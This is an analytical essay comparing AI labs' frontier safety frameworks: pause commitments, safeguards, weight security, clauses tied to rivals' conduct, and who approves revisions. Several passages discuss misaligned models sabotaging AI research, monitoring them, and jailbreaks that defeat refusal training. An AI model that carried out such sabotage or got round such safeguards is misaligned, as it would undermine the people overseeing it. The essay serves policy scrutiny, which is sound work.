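In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, along with the steps for pausing training and deleting weights. Williams and Freund concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on GovAI's research blog, that Anthropic no longer implies it will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable. Anthropic justifies the change mainly by the collective action problem, and it kept a duty to delay in only two situations, both of which depend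 on its rivals.

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This gives some idea of the company's intentions, but a promise only to consider pausing would be hard to break. Williams and Freund point out that it is not even clear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

### What Anthropic put in its place

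Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarizes both lists, using the thresholds in version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
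| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security that can resist state hackers |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
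| Automated AI research | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, and externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The two columns are similar in the first row and very different in the last. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation for known weapons. For automated research, it writes that it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and turned the ones it might be unable to implement alone into recommendations, which is roughly the pattern to expect if whether a commitment survives depends on how difficult it is to meet.

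The first row also includes a promise that is close to a written ratchet. Anthropic may change the details of its ASL-3 protections, but it promises to keep them "equally or more robust" over time. A later version of the policy could remove that promise.

Anthropic puts its plans for harder problems in a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to make the company's own red-teaming (attacking its safeguards to find weaknesses) better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and promises to grade its progress openly, but they are not hard commitments. The company will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it failed to reach it. It keeps old Roadmaps on its website, so readers can see when it has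 lowered a goal.

The other new instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models together, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, whereas a system card, the usual safety document, mostly describes the model it is released with. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, and discusses whether it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations and met the corresponding standards. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and report any important safeguard that has changed since the previous report.

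The idea grew out of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write one for every frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it wrote one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Under version 2 of the RSP, before deploying a model that needed ASL-3, Anthropic's staff had to compile a Safeguards Report showing that the company met that standard. If they could not show this, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training. A Risk Report does not have to show that the company meets a set standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read it and decide what to do. They may go ahead even if they conclude that the risk is high, provided the report explains why. If their case rests largely on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate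 body that helps oversee the company.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the second score was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. A model with High abilities could therefore be released if safeguards brought its score down to Medium. Fortune (2025) overstated the change in version 2 when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk".

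The larger change was in how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards work. Staff produced the beta's second score by rerunning the tests for dangerous capabilities with the model's safeguards switched on. A model trained to refuse would do badly on these tests and appear safe, even if a good jailbreak could still get dangerous answers from it. Stein-Perlman called this approach "deeply confused", and OpenAI later described it as flawed.

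Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff identify the ways severe harm could occur, choose safeguards against each, and set a test of how well each safeguard works. They put the results in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI notes that its use of these reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP", which had introduced them six months earlier. Borrowing this idea from Anthropic led OpenAI to ask for better evidence, whereas the criteria it drew from Meta's framework had helped it justify covering fewer risks.

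OpenAI replaced its fixed score with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the new version has stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice. Stein-Perlman objected that the phrase could describe the right standard for any dangerous capability. The method of assessment did improve, but an outsider can no longer tell what result would count as a failure.

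The obligations at High depend on the risk area:

| Risk area | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external release | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

The last row is odd because protection against theft is the only safeguard it clearly requires, even though a model that works as a capable assistant to every OpenAI researcher would have many opportunities to sabotage the company's work. OpenAI does list a safeguards report on misalignment as a "potential response" if a model can also act independently for long periods, but it leaves the details for later. Version 2 still goes further than the beta, which barely dealt with misaligned models.

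If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On paper, this is stricter than the beta, which stopped development only if a model still scored Critical after OpenAI had applied safeguards. Since Anthropic's rewrite, it has also been the clearest rule for stopping development in any of the three labs' frameworks.

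The rule still leaves OpenAI much discretion. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, and it does not have to publish them. A separate sentence requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a plan alone would not be enough, but OpenAI also judges whether the safeguards meet that requirement. In August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that Astra might be Critical, it announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training in a post on its website. The framework in force still had no Critical standard.

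### Google's safety cases and Meta's release rule

Google relies more on a procedure than on particular safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff develop protections for a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, test them, and assess the remaining risk. They also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a particular use. An internal governance body must accept the assessment before Google releases the model externally. For the lower Tracked Capability Levels, staff write the assessment but don't need a safety case.

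When a model crosses a weapons, cyber or manipulation threshold, Google requires this review only for external release. For automated research and misalignment thresholds, the review also covers internal uses that Google considers high-risk. Further development never requires the review, only adequate security. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had nearly the same rule, under which Anthropic only had to meet the security standard to resume training.

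Google's framework gives examples of protections, such as monitoring, user verification and bug bounties, but Google may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches the threshold. Waiting lets Google respond to current threats, but it also means that nobody can compare the safeguards with a list written before a release depended on them.

Between the two versions of its framework that Zhu counts, Meta changed the rule for models in its High tier from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This is the starkest change of wording in any of the frameworks, but its effect depends on whether Meta assigns the tier based on a model's abilities before mitigation or the risk that remains afterwards. If the tier reflects abilities before mitigation, the old rule was a ban and Meta has lifted it. If it reflects the remaining risk, the old rule already allowed Meta to release a model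 once safeguards had moved it into a lower tier. The new rule may then be more permissive, because Meta could release a model while its remaining risk was still High.

To release a model rated High, Meta staff first had to show under the old rule that it no longer belonged in that category, whereas now they have to show that mitigations exist.

### Protecting the weights

Security deserves separate treatment because theft of a model's weights defeats most other safeguards. It is also where labs most often borrow an outside standard, a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights. Each level describes the attackers a company should be able to stop.

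| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Thresholds at which the labs recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Google, with additions: weapons, cyberattack and manipulation |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Google: acceleration of AI research |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Google: full automation of AI research. Anthropic, roughly: novel weapons and automated research |
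| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | None |

Google calls its version of the second level "Security Level 2+". It takes RAND's level 2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. These may include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and people on call around the clock to respond to incidents.

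Google stops there because it thinks the people a model would help most with weapons are unlikely to have the skill to steal it. It admits that state hackers might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and does not think higher security would be worth the harm to innovation. Despite that harm, it recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate research, because a thief with enough computing power could use one to quickly build something far more dangerous.

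These levels bind Google less than they appear to in the table. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's concrete measures. It can also accept security below the recommended level if it still judges that security adequate, for example because rivals protect similar models no better, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or the ten or so other groups with comparable resources. Labs rarely quantify the effort involved, but Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

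On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework narrowed the list of attackers its security standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign power. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote, but the footnote defines a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill, as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Among employees, the standard therefore covered only those who had no such access and could not request it.

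Anthropic argued that the threats behind ASL-3 did not require protection against employees who might steal the model's weights. In the weapons scenario, many users would gain access to a model without safeguards, which Anthropic considered more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on every question than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. For automated research, its concern was sabotage by the model, which could happen without any theft.

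The argument about sabotage is fairly persuasive, but the one about weapons has a gap. If a single employee posted the weights online, anyone with the right hardware could run the model without safeguards, which is the scenario Anthropic describes. That may be unlikely, but Anthropic's changelog does not address it. The company made the change in the same month that it first had to meet the standard.

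Version 3.0 then removed the next level of security from Anthropic's obligations. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress needed at least the ASL-4 security standard, which was meant to stop theft by states. The closest equivalent, RAND's level 4, is now only a recommendation for the industry. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic also recommends controls against malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive.

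OpenAI requires practices for High models such as encryption, multi-factor authentication, separate network segments, and regular audits by outside firms, but it does not use RAND's levels or name the attackers it means to stop. These practices are ordinary in good corporate security, and Stein-Perlman complained that nobody could judge from them how secure the company was. He wanted OpenAI to list the actors it does and does not plan to withstand, as Anthropic does. Outsiders could criticise Anthropic for excluding insiders only because it had published such a list. OpenAI could also exclude insiders without changing its framework.

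### Whether an outsider could spot a missing safeguard

All the frameworks mix three kinds of promise. A lab can commit to a specific measure, such as publishing a report by a certain date. It can commit to a specific outcome, such as stopping a certain kind of attacker, and choose how to achieve it. Or it can promise to do whatever it judges adequate.

| Framework | Named measure | Named outcome | Matter of judgement |
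|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if nothing else is enough | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Whether the case for the safeguards is "compelling" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it built | Whether the benefits justify the risk |
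| OpenAI, version 2 | Multi-factor authentication, outside security audits | No fixed level | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google, version 3.1 | Write a safety case before external release | The security goals of a RAND level, as a recommendation | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" |

OpenAI's security practices are the most specific items in its framework, but the public cannot tell whether the company follows them. Other commitments are easier to check. Anyone can notice that a Risk Report is late, and outside researchers can test some outcomes by attacking a released model to see whether its safeguards hold.

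Suppose each lab released a model that could help novices make a known biological weapon, without classifiers to screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic would now be in clear breach of its policy, because version 3.4 includes classifiers among the protections the company will maintain. A red-teamer could soon discover that they were missing. Under version 2.2, the breach would have been harder to establish, because the ASL-3 standard called for several layers of defence but didn't name classifiers.

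Missing classifiers would not prove that OpenAI had broken its framework. The framework lists automated blocking as one possible safeguard, but OpenAI describes the list as illustrative. Staff could rely instead on training the model to refuse, or on restricting access to people they trust. An outsider would have to show that these alternatives were insufficient, without seeing the full Safeguards Report or knowing what OpenAI counts as sufficient.

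Google's framework would give an outsider even less information, because it lists deployment safeguards only as examples of what a suite "may include". It requires a safety case, but the public might never see it. Meta's phrase "Deploy with mitigations" rules out releasing a High model with no protection, but almost any filter or refusal training would satisfy it.

The result is different for a security failure. Suppose a lab discovered that criminals could probably steal its most dangerous model, and kept training a stronger one. Version 2.2 of the RSP would have obliged Anthropic to pause. Version 3.4 obliges it to maintain its security controls and report significant changes, but sets no consequence for falling short. Anthropic's current text is therefore easier to check on which safeguards should exist, but is less specific about what must happen if they don't.

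### Whether the commitments were hollowed out

The natural criticism of version 3.0 is that Anthropic kept the thresholds but dropped the actions it had promised to take when they were crossed. Williams and Freund at first held a version of this view, arguing that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments and other labs to act. They think a report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptably high but defends the release anyway will not cause the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its reporting practices.

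On reflection, they came to view the rewrite more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment, pause when required, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use an existing exception for rivals' conduct, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own model added. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. They also say they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

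This defence works best for security against state hackers, which a single company may be unable to achieve on any budget it can afford. It works less well for some other commitments Anthropic dropped. Once a model could automate entry-level research, Version 2.2 required an "affirmative case" that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic could have kept this requirement without its rivals' cooperation, though writing such a case takes effort. Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground, but they do not have to show that the risks are acceptable. Williams and Freund themselves thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

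A promise can also change what a company does long before the company breaks it, contrary to the defence's assumption that such a promise is worth little. Anthropic counts the old RSP's "forcing function" among its successes, saying that the prospect of missing a requirement made different parts of the company work on safeguards they might otherwise have put off. Williams and Freund cite Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, on how much effort the ASL-3 protections took. Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will create the same pressure, but missing a Roadmap goal leads only to a poor grade that Anthropic gives itself, whereas missing the standard under the old policy could stop a product.

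However, several of the new duties are stricter than anything in version 2.2. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic tightened some of these duties after February. It must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review. But where Anthropic used to share the unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff, it now has to share them with at least 200 employees.

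Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had in place, but it withdrew a promise about future models. Its own plan differs most from what it recommends to everyone else for the models that would have tested that promise.

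## Clauses that tie one lab's safeguards to its rivals' conduct

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each written provisions that make their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. Such a clause may let a lab do less because a rival is careless, or oblige it to do more because a rival is careful. Anthropic's older clause let it do less, while its current ones oblige it to do more. But Anthropic added the current clauses in the same revision that removed its unilateral commitment to pause.

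| Framework | When the clause applies | What follows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, probably older) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, version 2 (Apr 2025) | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful risk, stay more protective than the rival |
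| Anthropic, version 3.0 (Feb 2026) | Anthropic leads, or all its rivals are careful | Anthropic must delay until its safeguards are good enough | Clear or strong evidence about rivals |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (Feb 2026) | A rival has a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Anthropic must try to match it | Strong evidence about the safeguard |
| Google, version 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Similar public models have few protections | Google may count this in favour of release | None specific to the argument |

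### Permission to do less

Anthropic's older clause is a footnote in version 2.2 of its RSP. There, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic set no limit on how far its safeguards could fall. The footnote belongs to the rule on changing the policy, so Anthropic would presumably have needed its board's approval.

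OpenAI attached more conditions. Under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards, but only in the same capability area, so a rival's weak safeguards in cybersecurity would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

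Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause does cover Critical models, but only if the rival also lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, like Fortune's report, mentioned only rivals that release a high-risk system. The framework also covers rivals that have developed one but not released it, although an unreleased model gives the public no new means of causing harm.

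The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but if the rival has no safeguards, almost any filter would meet it. The main constraint on OpenAI would then be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI would assess given that the rival's model already exists.

Rivals' conduct can also affect a release in a less conspicuous way. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how rivals protect similar models, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. The conditions in section 4.3 do not explicitly apply to this assessment. If the group found a safeguard sufficient partly because rivals had already raised the baseline risk, OpenAI could argue that it had not adjusted its requirements and had nothing to announce.

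The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, has no competitor clause. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. A rival's carelessness could therefore loosen OpenAI's voluntary rules without directly loosening the ones it published for regulators, though OpenAI itself assesses the risk under both.

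### Anthropic's Appendix A

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the footnote with three scenarios in an appendix to version 3.0 of the RSP. All three remain in version 3.4. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic now defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a team design a novel biological weapon, but could not automate AI research, would not trigger a delay under either scenario.

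If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to achieve this. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. For example, if it were a year ahead but needed eighteen months to finish its safeguards, the duty would lapse at least six months before they were ready.

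**All rivals are careful.** Suppose competitors also have highly capable models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can. This condition is demanding because a single reckless competitor would release Anthropic from the duty, however careful the others were. If there were four competitors with highly capable models, each with an independent 80% chance of convincing Anthropic that it was careful, the duty would apply only 41% of the time.

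**A rival has a better safeguard.** If a competitor introduces a measure that reduces the main risks significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it for similar or less effort or cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, though it need not delay anything. This is the closest any of the three labs comes to writing a race to the top into its framework, and it is not limited to highly capable models. The exemption for cost could matter, however, because a hardware protection might be cheap for a company that designs its own chips but far more expensive for Anthropic.

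Appendix A has no scenario in which rivals are careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. It still plans to keep its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and the steps it took to warn the public and encourage regulation. In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to invest in making the case for regulation, whereas here it promises to report what it did.

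Every scenario in Appendix A adds to Anthropic's obligations, and none lets it lower a safeguard. In that respect the current policy is stricter than version 2.2, whose footnote applied even to safeguards already in place. But version 2.2 required adequate safeguards by default, with an exception for when rivals were careless. The current policy treats delay as the exception, and rivals' carelessness is one of several circumstances in which Anthropic may proceed.

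The change also reverses the effect of uncertainty. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards when it cannot tell how careful a rival is, because it has not confirmed a lapse. Anthropic need not delay in that situation, because it lacks strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic expects to have too little information in many cases and says it will use its best judgement. It hopes that developers will demonstrate their safety work in ways that others can assess. If a lab keeps its safeguards secret, even for good reasons, Anthropic is less likely to have to match them.

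Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also depend on rivals' conduct, since a lab can need less protection when its rivals are more careful. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible safety regime, so companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

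### Google's use of marginal risk

Google has no separate competitor clause, but if one of its models reaches a weapons, cyber or manipulation threshold, it may consider the capabilities and mitigations of other publicly available models when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For example, Google says that if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

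Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to announce that it has relied on this argument, or to remain more protective than the rival. The exception to Google's recommended security levels likewise requires the company only to match similar models. Two labs that each promised only to match the other could both lower their standards to the same point, which they could not do if each had promised to be stricter than the other.

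Google does not list rivals' models among the considerations for deployment at its automated research and misalignment thresholds, although the security exception still applies there. This distinction makes sense because the risks of misuse overlap between labs. Someone whom Google's model refuses to help with a weapon may get the same help from another model. But a misaligned model with access to Google's systems can do damage there regardless of how many misaligned models other companies run. If two such models each posed 10 points of risk, the total would be about 20, so neither lab could use the other's model to argue that its own added little risk.

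Google also observes that some mitigations protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. In its current framework, Google does not say whether this affects its own obligations.

### Two labs and 11 points of risk

Suppose Lab A and Lab B have equally capable models that could help someone make a weapon. With good safeguards, neither model adds any risk. The first release without safeguards adds 10 points of risk, on some agreed scale. The second adds only 1, because most people who would misuse it can already use the first. Each lab has set itself a limit of 5 points.

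Under a total-risk rule, a lab judges its model as if no other model existed. Anthropic describes its earlier policy this way, apart from the exception in the footnote. That policy aimed to reduce its models' "absolute risk levels" regardless of what other developers did. Under a marginal-risk rule, a lab counts only the risk its own release adds to what already exists.

| What Lab B has done | What Lab A would add by releasing without safeguards | Total-risk rule | Marginal-risk rule |
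|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its safeguards | 10 points | Lab A may not | Lab A may not |
| Released without safeguards | 1 point | Lab A may not | Lab A may |

While both labs have safeguards, the marginal-risk rule prevents either from dropping them first, because doing so would add twice the risk its limit allows. But B might underestimate its model and release it without safeguards. Under the total-risk rule, A would keep its own safeguards, and the risk would return to zero once B corrected its mistake. Under the marginal-risk rule, A may drop its safeguards too, which would bring the total risk to 11.

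When B discovers its mistake, correcting it removes only 1 point, because A's model is still available. A faces the same calculation. Each lab can truthfully say that its own model adds 1 point, but together these account for only 2 of the 11 points. The labs could remove all 11 only by restoring their safeguards together. A marginal-risk rule can therefore turn one lab's mistake into a downward ratchet, even if both labs apply it honestly.

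More labs make the problem worse. If ten labs follow the first and each adds 1 point, the total reaches 20, even though ten of the eleven releases were well within the limit. A rival that publishes its model's weights also makes the change hard to reverse, because it cannot recall downloaded copies.

Either lab may release without waiting for the other to go first. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will release without safeguards, it can expect its own release to add 10 − 9*p* points, which is less than 5 once *p* exceeds about 56%. If each lab thinks the other is 60% likely to go ahead, each expects to add 4.6 points, so both may release. The footnote in version 2.2 was vulnerable to this reasoning, because Anthropic included rivals "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. OpenAI avoids it by requiring confirmation that the rival has already acted.

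The numbers also depend on the two models being equally capable. If A's model is better or easier to use, its release could add much more than 1 point. Labs usually build frontier models because they expect them to be better than existing models, so equal capability is least likely for the releases that matter most.

### Deterring or inviting careless rivals

The case for a competitor clause is strongest after the first release, because A's restraint then prevents only 1 of 11 points of risk, while A may fall behind. Anthropic's rewrite relies on this collective-action argument, which is fairly good if B will proceed regardless of what A does.

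But B may respond to A's clause. If B hopes to win customers with a less restricted model, the clause might deter it, because B knows it has less to gain if A will follow. If B is mainly afraid that A will release first, the clause makes that fear more reasonable, and B may prepare to loosen its own safeguards. An unconditional promise from A would reassure B, but would also let a more cynical B take A's customers without A loosening its safeguards in response. The clause's effect therefore depends largely on what B wants and on whether B believes that A will keep to its conditions.

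A more practical objection is that each lab judges its rivals for itself. Williams and Freund worried that a lab would be tempted to understate its own marginal risk. A lab can also underestimate its rivals' safeguards by mistake, because it cannot see all of them.

Suppose safeguards have a strength from 0 to 100, and each lab may lower its own to one point above its rival's. If each lab can see the other's full strength, this rule quickly stops a slide. If B is at 30, A can go down to 31, and B then cannot go any lower. Now suppose that 10 points of each lab's strength are invisible from outside. Each lab can then drop below its rival while believing it is still the more protective one. A sees B's 30 as 20 and lowers its own safeguards to 21. B sees A at 11 and goes down to 12, then A sees B at 2 and goes down to 3.

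OpenAI's other conditions should stop such a slide much sooner, because they require rigorous confirmation, which visible strength hardly provides, and don't allow the overall risk to rise. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision about its safeguards. Anthropic also requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a case that rests largely on marginal risk. Neither body is a regulator, but the Trust is at least separate from the managers who want to release the model.

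Better information about rivals would help more than further conditions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures that change the labs' incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier. Monitoring could directly increase Anthropic's obligations under its Appendix A, because it would supply the evidence that the two duties to delay require.

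### Copying or parallel reasoning

Going by the dates, OpenAI could have borrowed its clause from Anthropic. In the RSP's changelog, Anthropic lists no such exception among the changes made in March or May 2025, so the footnote probably dates from October 2024 or earlier, at least six months before OpenAI's clause. OpenAI also knew the October version, which it acknowledges in connection with Safeguards Reports, but it credits nobody for section 4.3.

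OpenAI may have taken the general idea from Anthropic, but the wording gives little sign of copying. Both companies promise an acknowledgment, but Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, while OpenAI would acknowledge that it had changed its safeguards. Only OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, and only Anthropic's footnote mentions lobbying the government.

The appendix in version 3.0 of the RSP came ten months after OpenAI's clause. Both companies write that they want to avoid a "race to the bottom", but that is a stock phrase in debates about competition. OpenAI's promise to be more protective than a careless rival also sounds like Anthropic's promise to "meet or exceed" its competitors, but Anthropic's applies when those competitors are careful.

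Google links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as part of the wider discussion that informed its own, so its staff presumably knew about their clauses, but the wording of Google's provision resembles neither company's. The provision may be older than April 2026, since Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a refined risk assessment process with version 3.0 in September 2025.

Parallel reasoning is the more likely explanation. Any lab worried about losing ground to less careful rivals could arrive at the marginal-risk argument on its own, and all three have accepted some version of it. Their rules would still have them respond differently if a careless rival released a dangerous model. Section 4.3 would require OpenAI to confirm the facts and announce any adjustment, while Google could include the rival's model in its ordinary risk assessment. Anthropic would have no safeguard requirement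 to adjust, but if it used the rival's conduct to justify going ahead, it would have to explain this in its next Risk Report.

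## Who can change a framework and what they must disclose

A lab can rewrite its competitor clause, just as it can its thresholds and safeguards. A commitment's value therefore depends partly on who must approve changes to it and whether anyone outside the lab would notice them.

### Who approves a revision

Anthropic describes its procedure most fully. Under version 3.4 of its RSP, the board approves changes "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust can advise on a revision but only the board can block it. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust more say over Risk Reports. The Trust can now request an external review and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. But the board could remove all these provisions without the Trust's consent, as long as it consulted the Trust first.

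The Trust may have more influence than this suggests, because Anthropic designed it to eventually elect a majority of the board. Trustees who cannot veto an amendment could still choose directors who would vote against it.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI appears to use this process both to release models and to revise its Preparedness Framework. If so, the executives who want to release a model can also approve a change to the rule that would block it. Anthropic's executives would need the board's vote to make such a change.

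OpenAI has a separate procedure for updating the Frontier Governance Framework, its legal compliance document. Seven offices and groups, including the Safety Advisory Group and the general counsel, may propose updates, and the legal department decides which are required. Material changes then go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight". OpenAI calls this an approval process but does not name an approver or say that either body can reject a change.

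Google has become less specific about who makes decisions under its framework. Zhu records that version 2.0 named three councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 added a governance section, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticised Google for not explaining who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. xAI discloses even less. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement for any of the four revisions to its framework, so xAI has not publicly explained them or said who made them.

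A lab can also change what its framework requires without amending it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", and the changelog covers only changes to the text. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewers do not focus on whether its decisions were good.

### What the labs publish with a revision

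Zhu sorted nineteen revisions by the kind of explanation that came with them. The categories included redlines, which mark every changed word; itemised changelogs, which list individual changes; and narrative accounts, which are usually blog posts.

| Developer | Redline | Itemised changelog | Narrative account | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
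| OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Naver | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Zhu estimates that the developers' accounts fail to identify most material changes. A redline shows every change, but readers have to work out which ones matter. Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 marks fifteen passages. Zhu judged that nine of them produced five material changes and the other six were editorial. Anthropic's prose notes are easier to read, but they left two of the five material changes unclear or unmentioned, including a change to which internal models a Risk Report must cover. In its website note, Anthropic wrote that neither of its two main updates significantly changed the policy's substance. It acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research only in the changelog.

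Anthropic published neither a redline nor an itemised list of changes for its largest revision, version 3.0. In the changelog, it called the update a comprehensive rewrite and linked to a post explaining its thinking. Zhu puts the whole account at more than 14,000 words. In it, Anthropic was open about loosening its unilateral commitments but did not mention dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. An itemised list would probably have been more useful than a redline, which would have marked almost everything in a complete rewrite.

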